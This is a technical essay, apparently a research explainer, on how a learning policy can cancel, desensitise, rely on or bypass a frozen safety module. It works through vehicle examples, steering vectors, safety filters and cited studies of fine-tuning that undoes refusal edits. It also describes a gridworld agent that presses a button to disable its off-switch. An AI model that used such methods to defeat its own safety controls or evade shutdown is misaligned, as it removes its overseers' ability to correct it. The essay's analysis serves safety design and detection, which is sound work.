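# Can a learning policy learn to cancel a fixed safety module?

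## A trainable part and a frozen part with one shared output

A learned controller is a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. Training can make the program very capable but also hard to predict, so engineers often add a second component, which training does not change, to correct the learned part or keep it within limits. Some cars on public roads work roughly this way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory the company's driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a neural network for the core driving alongside a "classical" safety stack. Researchers do something similar with language models when they add a fixed vector to a model's internal signals to push it toward, say, refusing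 more requests.

The *learner* is the part of the system whose parameters change during training. The *safety module* is the frozen part that corrects or restricts the learner. A *proposal* is the learner's output before the module acts, and the *executed action* is what the system does after the learner and module combine. For example, if a driving model plans to overtake and a safety module blocks the plan, the proposal is overtaking and the executed action is staying in lane.

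### What training changes

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation the thermostat faces, here the current temperature. Its *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that scores each step: +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions, such as "heater on below 70°F"; more generally, it gives every action a probability in every state. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

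return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , with γ between 0 and 1

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A designer's preference does not affect that search unless the reward includes it.

In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Gradient descent* sets these numbers by working out how a small change to each parameter would alter an error score, moving the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeating, often many thousands of times. When the score is a return, which should go up, the same procedure moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. A *frozen* parameter keeps its value during training, but every computation still uses it, so the frozen part affects what the trainable part learns.

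*Fine-tuning* is training that starts from a network with useful abilities instead of from random numbers. For language models, where fine-tuning is the norm, the state is a prompt, the action is the model's whole reply, and the reward is usually a single score for that reply. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a chosen reference, typically the model before fine-tuning.

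### Five ways to join the parts

Write u for the learner's proposal, m for what the module contributes and a for the executed action. The plainest way to join them is to add:

a = u + m

Roboticists have used this sum for years under the name *residual policy*. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, trained a network whose output they added to that of a fixed controller. In most of their tasks, a simulated Fetch robot had to push blocks around a table or drag them with a hook. They initialised the network's last layer to zero, so training began with exactly the controller's behaviour. The fixed controller drops out of the sum's derivative with respect to the network's parameters, so they could build on controllers that have no usable derivative. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on robot hands, Johannink and colleagues did much the same with a physical robot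 on a contact-heavy assembly task. A common variant multiplies the learner's output by a constant. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it as a = m + ω·u, with ω between 0 and 1. In most of this work the fixed controller supplies the basic competence and the learned part corrects it. A safety module has the reverse role, correcting the learned part, but the arithmetic is the same.

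Language models do not output a speed or a joint angle. They output a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A module can add its own scores before that step. Writing ℓ for the learner's logits:

probability of token x ∝ exp(ℓ(x) + m(x)) = exp(ℓ(x)) × exp(m(x))

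Adding logits therefore multiplies probabilities, which are then rescaled to sum to one. Suppose four options have equal scores and so 25% each. If the module subtracts 2 from the score of one option, its probability falls to about 4% and each of the others rises to about 32%. *CARE* (2025), a paper on keeping language models safe while they generate text, tests this kind of correction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The module is an uncensored variant of the same model with a deliberately unsafe system prompt. *CARE* multiplies the variant's logits by a constant and subtracts them from the original model's, so tokens that the variant scores highly become less likely. FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein that *CoGate* (2026) describes, multiplies the base model's probabilities directly by the output of a separate predictor for the wanted attribute. Neither method trains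 the model that the module corrects, but the formula would be the same if it did.

A module can also act earlier, inside the network. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, and a *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to them:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v the vector and α its strength. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, obtained v by feeding Llama 2 Chat pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter at the end. One letter marked an answer that displays a behaviour such as sycophancy, and the other marked the opposite answer. The vector v is the average difference in activations between the two versions. Adding v at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model made the behaviour more common, and subtracting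 it made the behaviour rarer. The formula looks like the sum of actions, but the vector affects the output only through the later layers, and fine-tuning may train those layers too.

*Masking* removes options altogether. Let safe(x) be 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one:

new probability of x = safe(x) × old probability of x ÷ total old probability of all permitted actions

Programmers get this result by overwriting the forbidden action's logit with a huge negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. After the mask, the forbidden action has a probability of practically zero and the other three have 33% each. Because the mask replaces the learner's score instead of subtracting from it, the original score no longer affects the result. Huang and Ontañón used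 masks to train agents that gather resources in μRTS, a small strategy game. Masking matters most in large games such as Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them illegal at any given moment. These masks enforce the rules of a game, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the same operation for safety, masking actions that a verification procedure has not certified as safe.

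*Projection* suits continuous actions, where there is no list to cross entries off. The module executes the safe action that lies nearest to the proposal:

a = the safe action that minimises the distance ‖a − u‖

When the proposal is already safe, it is itself the nearest safe action, so the module does nothing. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) placed such a "safety layer" on top of a policy network and tested it in simulation, with data-centre cooling and robots as intended applications. A few of the projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey have run on physical robot arms. A closely related method, *replacement*, swaps an unsafe proposal for a fallback action, regardless of how close the fallback is to the proposal.

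Projection can also be applied inside the network. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space associated with a language model's default helpful persona. Its "activation capping" method raises an activation's component along that direction to a threshold if it falls below it, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount every time. On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful answers to a set of jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance on ability tests.

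### Two vehicles

That difference is easier to see in a vehicle that chooses only its speed. Its reward is −(speed − 5)², which peaks at 0 when the speed is 5. The designers consider 5 too fast and add a safety module, but the reward has no term for the module.

In the *offset* case, the module subtracts 2 from the speed the learner commands. This is an instance of adding actions, with m = −2. In the *cap* case, the module limits the speed to 3 and leaves lower commands unchanged, which is a projection onto the speeds up to 3.

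| Speed commanded | Offset: speed executed | Offset: reward | Cap: speed executed | Cap: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −25 | 2 | −9 |
| 3 | 1 | −16 | 3 | −4 |
| 5 | 3 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |

Suppose the learner trained alone and arrived at a command of 5. When the designers first fit the module, both vehicles drive at 3, so a road test would show no difference between them. The difference appears if the learner keeps training. Under the offset, raising the command above 5 still increases the reward, and a command of 7 restores the full speed of 5. Under the cap, every command from 3 upward produces the same speed and the same reward.

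### Why designers freeze the safety part

A part that never changes needs checking only once. Simplex, a classical design in control engineering, is based on this idea. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one, and switches to the simpler one when continuing would break a safety condition. The backup doesn't have to perform as well as the main controller. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety.

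The split also has a practical reason, because learned components change too often for anyone to recertify the entire system with each version. Designers hope to attach the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, to the gate that checks proposals, so that engineers can retrain or replace the learner without repeating the argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this *separation* in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*.

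Frozen parts are also easy to reuse. Dalal and colleagues fitted the constraint model in their safety layer once per task, from 1,000 episodes of random actions, and found that training it further alongside the policy brought no benefit. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to produce a steering vector. A correction to one model's logits can also be applied to another model. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a method that takes the difference between a small model's logits before and after fine-tuning and adds it to a large model's logits. This recovered up to 73% of the helpfulness that fine-tuning the large model would have given.

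Freezing a safety module means only that its parameters stay fixed while the learner trains, so the module does not have to be simple or hand-written. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer contains a neural network. Waymo calls its validation layer AI-based, but does not say whether engineers hold it fixed while they retrain the driver.

Wan and colleagues prove that separation can follow from this for a gate that admits or rejects proposals. Their bound on the probability of a safety violation stays the same even if someone swaps in a hostile learner halfway through a run. The proof requires the gate to certify a whole set of actions at once, with a known limit on the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. It also requires that the learner have no other route to the motors and no influence over what the gate certifies, and that a verified fallback be ready.

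The paper uses an example to show why a whole set is needed. A gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. The learner makes only unsafe proposals and can try again after each rejection. If the test errors are independent, the chance that something unsafe gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty, even though the gate and its error rate per proposal haven't changed.

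The offset vehicle has the same problem in a simpler form. Its frozen module subtracts 2 from the commanded speed throughout training, but the car's actual speed still depends on what the learner commands. The car drives at 3 if the learner commands 5, and at 5 if the learner has learned to command 7.

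## Five possible results of training, and how to tell them apart

Suppose an engineer tests the offset vehicle after much further training and measures its speed at 5, the same as before it had the module. A report that the safety module has stopped working would not distinguish between two possible faults. The module may still be subtracting 2, but from a command that has risen to 7, or the subtraction may no longer affect the car's speed. The car will behave differently in each case if someone later removes the module.

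Training can leave a learner and a frozen module in at least five conditions:

- *Cancellation*: the learner has shifted its output by the opposite of the correction, so the combined output is what it would be if the module were absent. If the module adds m, the proposal has moved from u to u − m, and (u − m) + m = u.
- *Desensitisation*: the system has changed so that the module's signal has less effect on the output.
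- *Reliance*: the combined output is safe, but only because the module keeps correcting unsafe proposals.
- *Bypass*: the system reaches the outcome that the module should prevent, through states, inputs or internal paths on which the module does not act.
- *Agreement*: the learner itself produces what the module would enforce, so the module has nothing to correct.

Desensitisation is the only one of the five results whose definition doesn't mention safety. A car that ignores its module and drives at 2 is safe, but no longer because of the module.

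### On, off and in between

Three measurements separate most of these conditions: the behaviour with the module on, the behaviour with it off, and the response as someone varies its strength. Training has to stop while the engineer takes them, or the learner will adapt to each new setting. With s for the module's strength, the offset vehicle obeys

speed = command − 2s

so s = 1 is the module as fitted and s = 0 is no module at all.

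| Offset vehicle | Module on (s = 1) | Module off (s = 0) | Half strength (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After cancellation | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| After desensitisation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test track filled in only the "on" column, where the two faults look the same because both cars drive at 5. With the module off, the car that learned to cancel it drives at 7, so the module still changes that car's speed by 2. The desensitised car drives at 5 whether the module is on or off.

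Real cases can be mixtures of these results. The "on" reading equals the "off" reading plus the module's effect, so any change in the "on" reading can be split into a change in the "off" reading and a change in the module's effect. If the car ends up at 5 with the module on and 6 with it off, the "on" speed has risen by 2, from 3 to 5. One unit comes from the higher command and the other from the module's effect shrinking from −2 to −1, so the rise is half cancellation and half desensitisation.

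Desensitisation cannot occur when the outputs are simply summed, because nothing trainable comes after the subtraction. The learner has to either process the signal after the module has acted, as the later layers of a language model do with a steering vector, or observe the result and react. Cruise control does the latter by reading the speedometer and raising the command to 5 + 2s, so the car drives at 5 whatever the value of s.

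The half-strength reading adds little in the table because the offset vehicle's response is linear in the module's strength. Language models often respond nonlinearly. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) measured S-shaped curves for a refusal vector, and the vector had less effect on models they had trained with steering switched on. If two readings both fall on a flat part of such a curve, the module appears to do nothing even though it would have a large effect at another strength.

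Researchers who study human movement solved the same problem with "catch trials", in which they remove a practised disturbance without warning. *Learning to push and learning to move* describes people who practised controlling how hard they pushed against a soft surface. When the researchers unexpectedly brought back the rigid surface, the subjects overshot. They had changed the command they sent in advance, which corresponds to cancellation. In *Stabilization Strategies for Unstable Dynamics*, some subjects coped with a destabilising force by stiffening their arms, and they stayed just as stiff when the force vanished. A stiff arm moves less under any push, so this is closer to desensitisation.

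A language model has shown an overshoot of the first kind. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" replies while adding a steering vector for an evil persona. After they removed the vector, the model's activations along the vector's direction were 7.0 lower than the original model's. After the same fine-tuning without the vector, they were 5.7 higher. Unlike a safety module, the vector pushes toward the harm, but the model shifted against the vector, as cancellation predicts.

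### Readings under a cap

For the vehicle with a speed limit of 3, changing the module's strength means moving the limit. Take one learner that commands 3 and another that commands 6:

| Capped vehicle | Limit at 3 | No limit | Limit at 2 | Limit at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (commands 3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reliance (commands 6) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The 6 is arbitrary, because the cap gives every command above 3 the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The module maps many unsafe proposals to one executed action, and they all earn the same return. In the paper's small demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy's proposals stayed outside the safe set throughout 50 updates.

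Lowering the limit to 2 distinguishes agreement from desensitisation in a car that happens to drive at 3. Both would give readings of 3 and 3, but a desensitised car would still drive at 3 under the lower limit.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested policies with the filter off, using simulated robots that had to cross an arena without hitting one another or the obstacles. During training, a projection filter corrected proposed actions that broke its collision-avoidance constraints. One policy learned behind this filter with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the filter, three robots using this policy collided in 98.3% of episodes, though all of them reached their goals, which is nearly a pure case of reliance. The researchers trained another policy with the same algorithm but also taught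 it to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision situations. It had no collisions in the same test, which is the result expected from agreement.

Taking that measurement on real drones could crash them. The learner proposes each action before the filter acts, so an engineer can instead log how much the filter changes it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) treats the size of the correction as a measure of how unsafe the proposed action was, and subtracts it from the reward to discourage such proposals. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) goes further by training the policy to limit "imaginary" violations, those that would have occurred without the filter.

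Logged corrections are a good substitute for turning the filter off for one step, but less good for a whole run. With the filter off, a single uncorrected action can lead to a situation that the filter had always prevented and that the learner has no practice in. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained a policy only on the safe actions that the robots had executed, without the extra training near collisions. With this policy, three robots collided in 8% of episodes, and sixteen robots collided in every episode. The researchers attributed the sixteen-robot result to the lack of crowded near-collision states in the training data.

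### Bypass needs a measure of outcomes

In a variant of the capped-vehicle example, the vehicle can also take a side road where the limit does not apply. The learner commands 3 on the main road and 5 on the side road, and it takes the side road whenever it can. An engineer who tests the limit on the main road, where it operates, will read 3 with the module on, 3 with it off and 2 with the limit lowered. These are the readings expected from agreement, and they are correct for the main road. The module works as designed, but people on the side road still encounter a car going at 5.

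To detect bypass, the engineer has to measure the outcome the module was meant to prevent, such as dangerous speed anywhere on the trip. The other readings are still necessary, because a top speed of 5 with the module on and 5 with it off would, on its own, look like desensitisation. The engineer can recognise bypass when the module responds normally at its own location but the bad outcome still occurs. This still requires knowing which outcomes to look for.

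*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where an agent walks across a grid to a goal and may pass a tile where an off-switch can freeze it. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this environment and reports that the tile freezes the agent in half of all episodes. In its figures, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if the agent gets through, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. A frozen agent never reaches the goal, so the detour earns more on average.

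Testing the tile in a run where the agent has not pressed the button doesn't reveal the problem, because the switch works as designed in that run. The average reward doesn't reveal it either, because the agent that presses the button has the higher average. The 2017 design therefore has a separate performance score that counts only episodes without an interruption. In those episodes, the detour lowers the score by 4 points. The 2026 version has no separate score for this environment, so an observer has to watch whether the agent steps on the button.

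### When nothing rewarded the loss

Training sometimes produces these results without pushing against the module. Language models become easier to talk into harmful replies even after fine-tuning on harmless material such as maths problems or code. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an old ability as a side effect of learning something new.

Suppose the offset vehicle trains on parking, and the training happens to disturb the parameters that held its cruising command at 5, so the command drifts to 7. The measurements are now 5 with the module on, 7 with it off and 6 at half strength, the same as after cancellation. They can show what changed in the system, but they can't establish the cause.

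To find the cause, the engineer needs more training runs, each starting from the same learner but with a different module. If the modules subtract 0, 2 and 4, a learner that compensates fully will end up commanding 5, 7 and 9, while one that only drifts will command 7 in all three runs. The run with no module is the most useful because it gives the learner nothing to compensate for.

Grant and colleagues' experiments come close to this design. They took a model they had already made "evil" and fine-tuned it further on evil replies, adding the vector at various strengths. Compared with the same training without the vector, the weakest setting lowered the trait by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale and the strongest by 88.4. In a separate comparison starting from the original model, a random vector of the same length as their usual one did almost nothing to prevent the trait. An effect that depends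 this much on the vector's strength and direction is hard to explain as forgetting. Results at strengths of 3 and above are weaker evidence, because there the vector also kept the model from learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report a case that is harder to classify. They edited the weights of five language models to suppress refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Here too the intervention made the models less safe, but the measurement question is the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies brought refusal back to 61% but left the edit almost entirely in place. It restored only about 1% of what the edit had removed, even though all the weights were free to change.

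As a control, Glass and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to unedited models, and the average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. They conclude that the training actively reversed the edit's effect. The control is useful but not decisive, because models that already refuse 90% of the time have little room to rise. SOLAR-10.7B, the one model that started lower, rose from 60% to 79% even though it had no edit to reverse. About 0.1% of the training examples were refusals, and these may teach refusal to any model that lacks it.

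The researchers suspect that the models found other internal routes to refusal, which would be bypass. They could have tested this by re-applying the steering after fine-tuning, but they did not. If the steering suppressed refusal again, the recovered behaviour would still depend on the old direction, but if it had little effect, other routes would be the better explanation.

### Taking the module away

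There are ordinary reasons to remove a safety module, such as computing time. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step for twenty robots, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds. Whether removing the module is wise depends on which condition the system is in.

If the policy has learned to cancel the module, removing the module leaves things worse than if it had never been fitted, because the car now does 7 instead of its original 5. The same happens if the policy drifted to 7 by forgetting. A fully desensitised system behaves the same before and after removal, so if it is unsafe, it was already unsafe with the module on.

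Reliance on the module is harmless while the module stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can train and run behind the same filter and converge to the best performance that the safety constraints permit, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also see no problem with a dependent policy if the filter remains in use. But if the module is removed or breaks down, the learner's proposed actions are carried out unfiltered, and safe behaviour with the module on doesn't show how unsafe those actions are.

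Agreement is the condition in which the safety module can be removed safely, but only in situations where someone has checked this. The policy that had learned to copy the filter had no collisions when the arena held three robots, but when Gadipudi and colleagues put in sixteen, 13% of episodes had a collision. Under bypass, removing the module changes little at first, because it was already failing to prevent harm on the side road. But if training continues, the learner can get more reward by speeding up on the main road as well.

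## The argument that an added correction can be learned away

Cancellation is the easiest of the five results to predict from theory, because a short proof shows when a learner can undo a correction without lowering its score. The proof covers modules that add something to the learner's output, like the offset that subtracts 2 from the vehicle's speed. It holds no matter how carefully the engineers chose the correction.

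### The proof

Write π for the learner's policy, so that π(s) is its proposal in state s, and m(s) for the module's correction in that state. The executed action is π(s) + m(s). Let J be the training objective, with higher scores being better. The proof needs two assumptions:

- J depends only on the executed actions.
- If the learner could have the policy π, it could also have the policy π − m.

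Take any policy π that the learner could have used without the module. Once the module is in place, the learner can use π − m instead, and its score is

J((π − m) + m) = J(π)

This works for every π, so the best possible score with the module is at least as high as the best possible score without it. If the learner could also have the policy π + m for every π, the substitution works in the other direction too, and the two best scores are equal:

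best J(π + m) = best J(π)

The extra condition fails if, for example, the module raises the best score by adding power to a car too weak to reach a speed of 5 by itself. Only the first half of the proof matters for undoing a correction. The offset vehicle can score 0 with a command of 5 if it has no module and 7 if it has one.

The vehicle makes a single choice, but the substitution also works for long runs in which each action affects the next state. The executed actions are the same in both cases, so the states and rewards are too. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) contains a more general theorem, which extends a 2001 result by Ravindran and Barto to continuous actions. The theorem covers two decision problems and a map from the actions of one to those of the other. If the map preserves rewards and next-state probabilities and reaches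 every action in the second problem, the best return from any state and action is the same in both problems.

Here the map takes a proposal u to the executed action u + m(s). With unlimited commands, it reaches every speed, so the theorem applies. With a speed limit of 3, no command leads to a speed of 5, so the theorem applies only to a smaller problem in which speeds above 3 don't exist.

Silver and colleagues use similar reasoning to train their residual policies. They define a new decision problem in which the environment adds the fixed controller's action to the network's output, then run standard reinforcement learning on it. A frozen safety module can also be treated as part of the environment, which makes a correction that protects people mathematically no different from a headwind that slows the car down.

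The proof shows that a policy that cancels the module exists and scores just as well. For training to produce such a policy, and for the result to be unsafe, six things have to hold:

1. The objective scores only the combined output.
2. The objective favours what the module prevents.
3. The learner can represent the opposite of the correction, and it can see whatever the correction depends on.
4. The learner has enough authority, meaning that it can move the combined output far enough.
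5. Nothing anchors the learner to its earlier proposals.
6. Training finds the optimum.

How far a real system meets these conditions is mostly an empirical question.

### What the objective rewards

Many objectives score only the combined output. In five of Silver and colleagues' six tasks, the reward is 1 if the object is close to its target and 0 if it isn't, no matter how much of the movement came from the network. Similarly, when fine-tuning a language model on example replies, the error score depends on the whole model's output probabilities, including the effect of any steering vector.

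A designer can break this condition by penalizing the learner for its proposals. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this for a filter by subtracting the size of its correction from the reward. The same penalty would have no effect on the offset vehicle, because the offset is 2 whatever the learner commands. Some training algorithms treat the learner's proposal as the executed action, and the proof does not directly apply to them.

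For the policy to learn to cancel the module, the objective must also favour what the module prevents. Suppose the car's reward were −(speed − 3)², which peaks at the safe speed. A car that commands 5 drives at 3 after the offset, so any change to its command would lower the reward, and training would not push the policy to cancel the module.

The proof still holds in this case. Without the module, the learner would have learned to command 3 by itself. If it had already learned this before the engineers fitted the offset, the car would drive at 1 until further training raised the command to 5. Training restores whatever speed the reward favours, whether or not that speed is safe. If the reward gives equal weight to both aims, as in −(speed − 5)² − (speed − 3)², it peaks at 4. The offset first lowers the car's speed to 3, and training then raises it back to 4.

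Glass and colleagues found some evidence that the direction of training pressure matters in practice. They tested two edits on five language models, one that suppressed refusal and one that shortened answers. Their fine-tuning data contained a few refusals but comparatively little that encouraged long answers. Fine-tuning on this data removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, but only 27% of the brevity edit's effect. In separate reinforcement learning runs, where the signal for refusal was much sparser, the refusal edit lost only 2% of its effect.

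Results varied widely around these averages. The brevity edit kept its full effect in all three Llama models, but only 29% of it in Qwen3-14B and none in SOLAR-10.7B. The reinforcement learning runs also used different data and settings, so Glass and colleagues do not formally compare them with the others. And the edits changed weights that training could alter, rather than adding a frozen module. The results support the idea that a correction lasts longer when training doesn't push against it, but the experiments did not test the whole argument.

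### Seeing and matching the correction

The vehicle's learner can cancel a constant offset by changing only one number. A correction that varies from state to state is harder to cancel, because the learner must produce the opposite correction in the right states.

Suppose the module subtracts 2 in half of all states, and the learner can't tell which half. It has to use the same command u in both, and its average loss (the reward with the sign reversed) is

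½(u − 2 − 5)² + ½(u − 5)²

This is lowest at u = 6, so the learner adds 1 to its old command. The car then drives at 4 when the module acts and at 6 when it doesn't. Half of the correction remains where the module acts, but in the half of the states where it doesn't act, the car now drives faster than it did before the module was added.

Silver and colleagues' robots had to make a similar compromise. In one task, the table had random bumps and the objects varied in shape, but the network received no information about either. It learned movements that worked for most bumps and shapes. In one example, these included something like lifting the hook over obstacles. The success rate rose from 55% to just under 80%.

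Other designs give the learner all the information it needs to cancel the fixed component. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021) trained a network to correct a frozen robot policy learned from demonstrations. The network receives the frozen policy's action as an input, which helps it make good corrections but could also let it cancel the action by subtracting it. Letting a learner read its safety module's output makes cancellation easier in the same way.

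A language model would have to cancel a steering vector through its weights. Glass and colleagues point out that weight matrices cannot absorb a constant vector exactly, because they only multiply the activations they receive. But fine-tuning can apparently come close. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that had generalised surprisingly far beyond their training data after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector.

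Reinforcement learning can also find useful vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained this way improved maths scores about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all the models and datasets tested. Neither experiment gave a model anything to cancel, but together they make it plausible that a model could learn the opposite of a fixed vector.

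*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) identifies a limit to this argument. Each layer in these models adds its output to its input. Steering after a layer shifts the whole sum, while fine-tuning the layer changes only the part it adds. The two methods can therefore express different functions, and one cannot always undo the other exactly. This limit probably matters most for modules whose correction depends on the incoming activations.

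A correction's effect on behaviour may not last even if the learner can't represent the correction's exact opposite. In Glass and colleagues' models, refusals returned even though fine-tuning left the edit almost entirely in place.

The learner also needs a large enough command range to cancel the offset. If the vehicle's highest possible command is 6, the offset keeps its speed at or below 4 however long the learner trains. Roboticists sometimes impose such limits deliberately, as in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), where a learned correction must stay within fixed bounds around a frozen controller.

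### How gradient descent cancels the offset

When the offset vehicle meets all six conditions, the calculation is short. Its loss is (u − 2 − 5)², or (u − 7)², and the slope of the loss is 2(u − 7). With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent changes the command to

new u = u − 0.1 × 2(u − 7)

The distance between the command and 7 therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step.

| Steps of training | Speed commanded | Speed executed | Share of the original error left |
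|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.40 | 3.40 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.72 | 3.72 | 64% |
| 5 | 6.34 | 4.34 | 33% |
| 10 | 6.79 | 4.79 | 11% |

The learner can come to cancel the safety module if a slightly higher command earns a slightly higher reward. It doesn't need information that the module exists or a goal of defeating it.

A car with no module that starts training with a command of 3 would also have exactly the executed speeds in the table. In this simple case, adding the module has the same effect on the car's behaviour as changing the learner's starting point.

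*Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods* (Hu and Lessard, 2017) explains why gradient descent doesn't stop partway. It shows that gradient descent is a form of *integral control*, in which a controller adds up past errors and acts on the total. The car's command at any point in training is its initial value minus a multiple of the sum of the slopes so far. As long as the car drives below 5, the slope isn't zero, so the sum keeps changing. The command settles only when the offset no longer affects the speed.

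Grant and colleagues measured a pressure of this kind in a language model by calculating which way training would push the activations at the layer where they added a steering vector. "Evil" training data pushed the activations toward the evil persona, but adding the evil vector reversed the push along that direction. A random vector of the same length produced an even larger shift against its own direction. This suggests that at least part of the pressure comes from the disturbance to the model's output, regardless of what the vector means. The measurement gives only the direction of the next small training step, so it doesn't establish how much of the vector training would eventually cancel.

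### Disturbances in control engineering

Since at least the 1950s, control engineers have built systems that learn to cancel disturbances. In *adaptive control*, a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, which lets a drone, for example, follow its planned path in an unknown wind. *Control-oriented meta-learning* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard form of the problem. The machine responds to u + Y(x)a, where u is the control signal, x is the machine's state, Y is a known function and a is a set of unknown numbers. The controller keeps an estimate â and subtracts Y(x)â from its signal.

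Engineers call the term Y(x)a a *matched* uncertainty because it enters the system where the control signal does, so the controller can cancel it. A correction that a safety module adds to the learner's action enters there too. The MIT rule, one of the oldest methods for adjusting the estimate, is essentially gradient descent on the squared tracking error, much like the training of the offset vehicle.

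Many results in adaptive control, unlike those for language models, are theorems. Under their assumptions, the machine's path converges to the planned one. Richards and colleagues stress that this can happen even if the estimate â does not converge to the true a. The controller learns on a "need-to-know" basis, so it has to cancel the disturbance only along the path it follows. By analogy, a learner might cancel a safety correction in the situations that come up in training and leave it intact elsewhere. A test in unfamiliar situations could then give the false impression that the module still works everywhere.

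Some disturbances are easier to cancel than others. According to *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020), an engineer can cancel an unknown constant disturbance by building an integrator into the controller. This is a case of the *internal model principle*, which is roughly that a controller can track its target reliably only if it contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to deal with. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves a general version. For a constant, the model is a running total, which gradient descent already provides. If a safety correction follows a complicated pattern over time, the learner has to reproduce that pattern to cancel it, and whether it can do so depends on what it can see and represent.

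### What an anchor preserves

The vehicle has had no reason so far to prefer one command over another, apart from the speed that results. Now add a cost of λu² for large commands, where λ sets how much the cost matters. The loss becomes

(u − 2 − 5)² + λu²

and the best command is 7/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the learner commands about 6.36 and the car drives at 4.36. The cost would slow the car even without the module, to 5/1.1, or about 4.55. The module's surviving effect is the difference between the two speeds:

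mλ/(1 + λ) = −2 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ −0.18

A small penalty preserves about 9% of the original correction of −2. Preserving half of it requires λ = 1, and preserving 90% requires λ = 9. But at λ = 9 the best command is 0.7, and after the offset the car would move backwards at 1.3.

Anchoring the learner to its old command with a cost of λ(u − 5)² is better. The surviving effect has the same formula, but the cost no longer slows a car that has no module. With λ = 9, the learner commands 5.2 and the car drives at 3.2.

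The KL penalty in language-model training is an anchor of this kind, but its effect depends on which outputs it compares. If it compares the learner's own output, before the module acts, with the learner's output before fine-tuning, it discourages cancellation. If it compares the combined output with that of the original model without the module, it encourages cancellation, because the learner can lower the penalty by cancelling the module. In the vehicle example, this corresponds to a penalty of λ(u − 2 − 5)², which adds to the existing pressure toward a command of 7.

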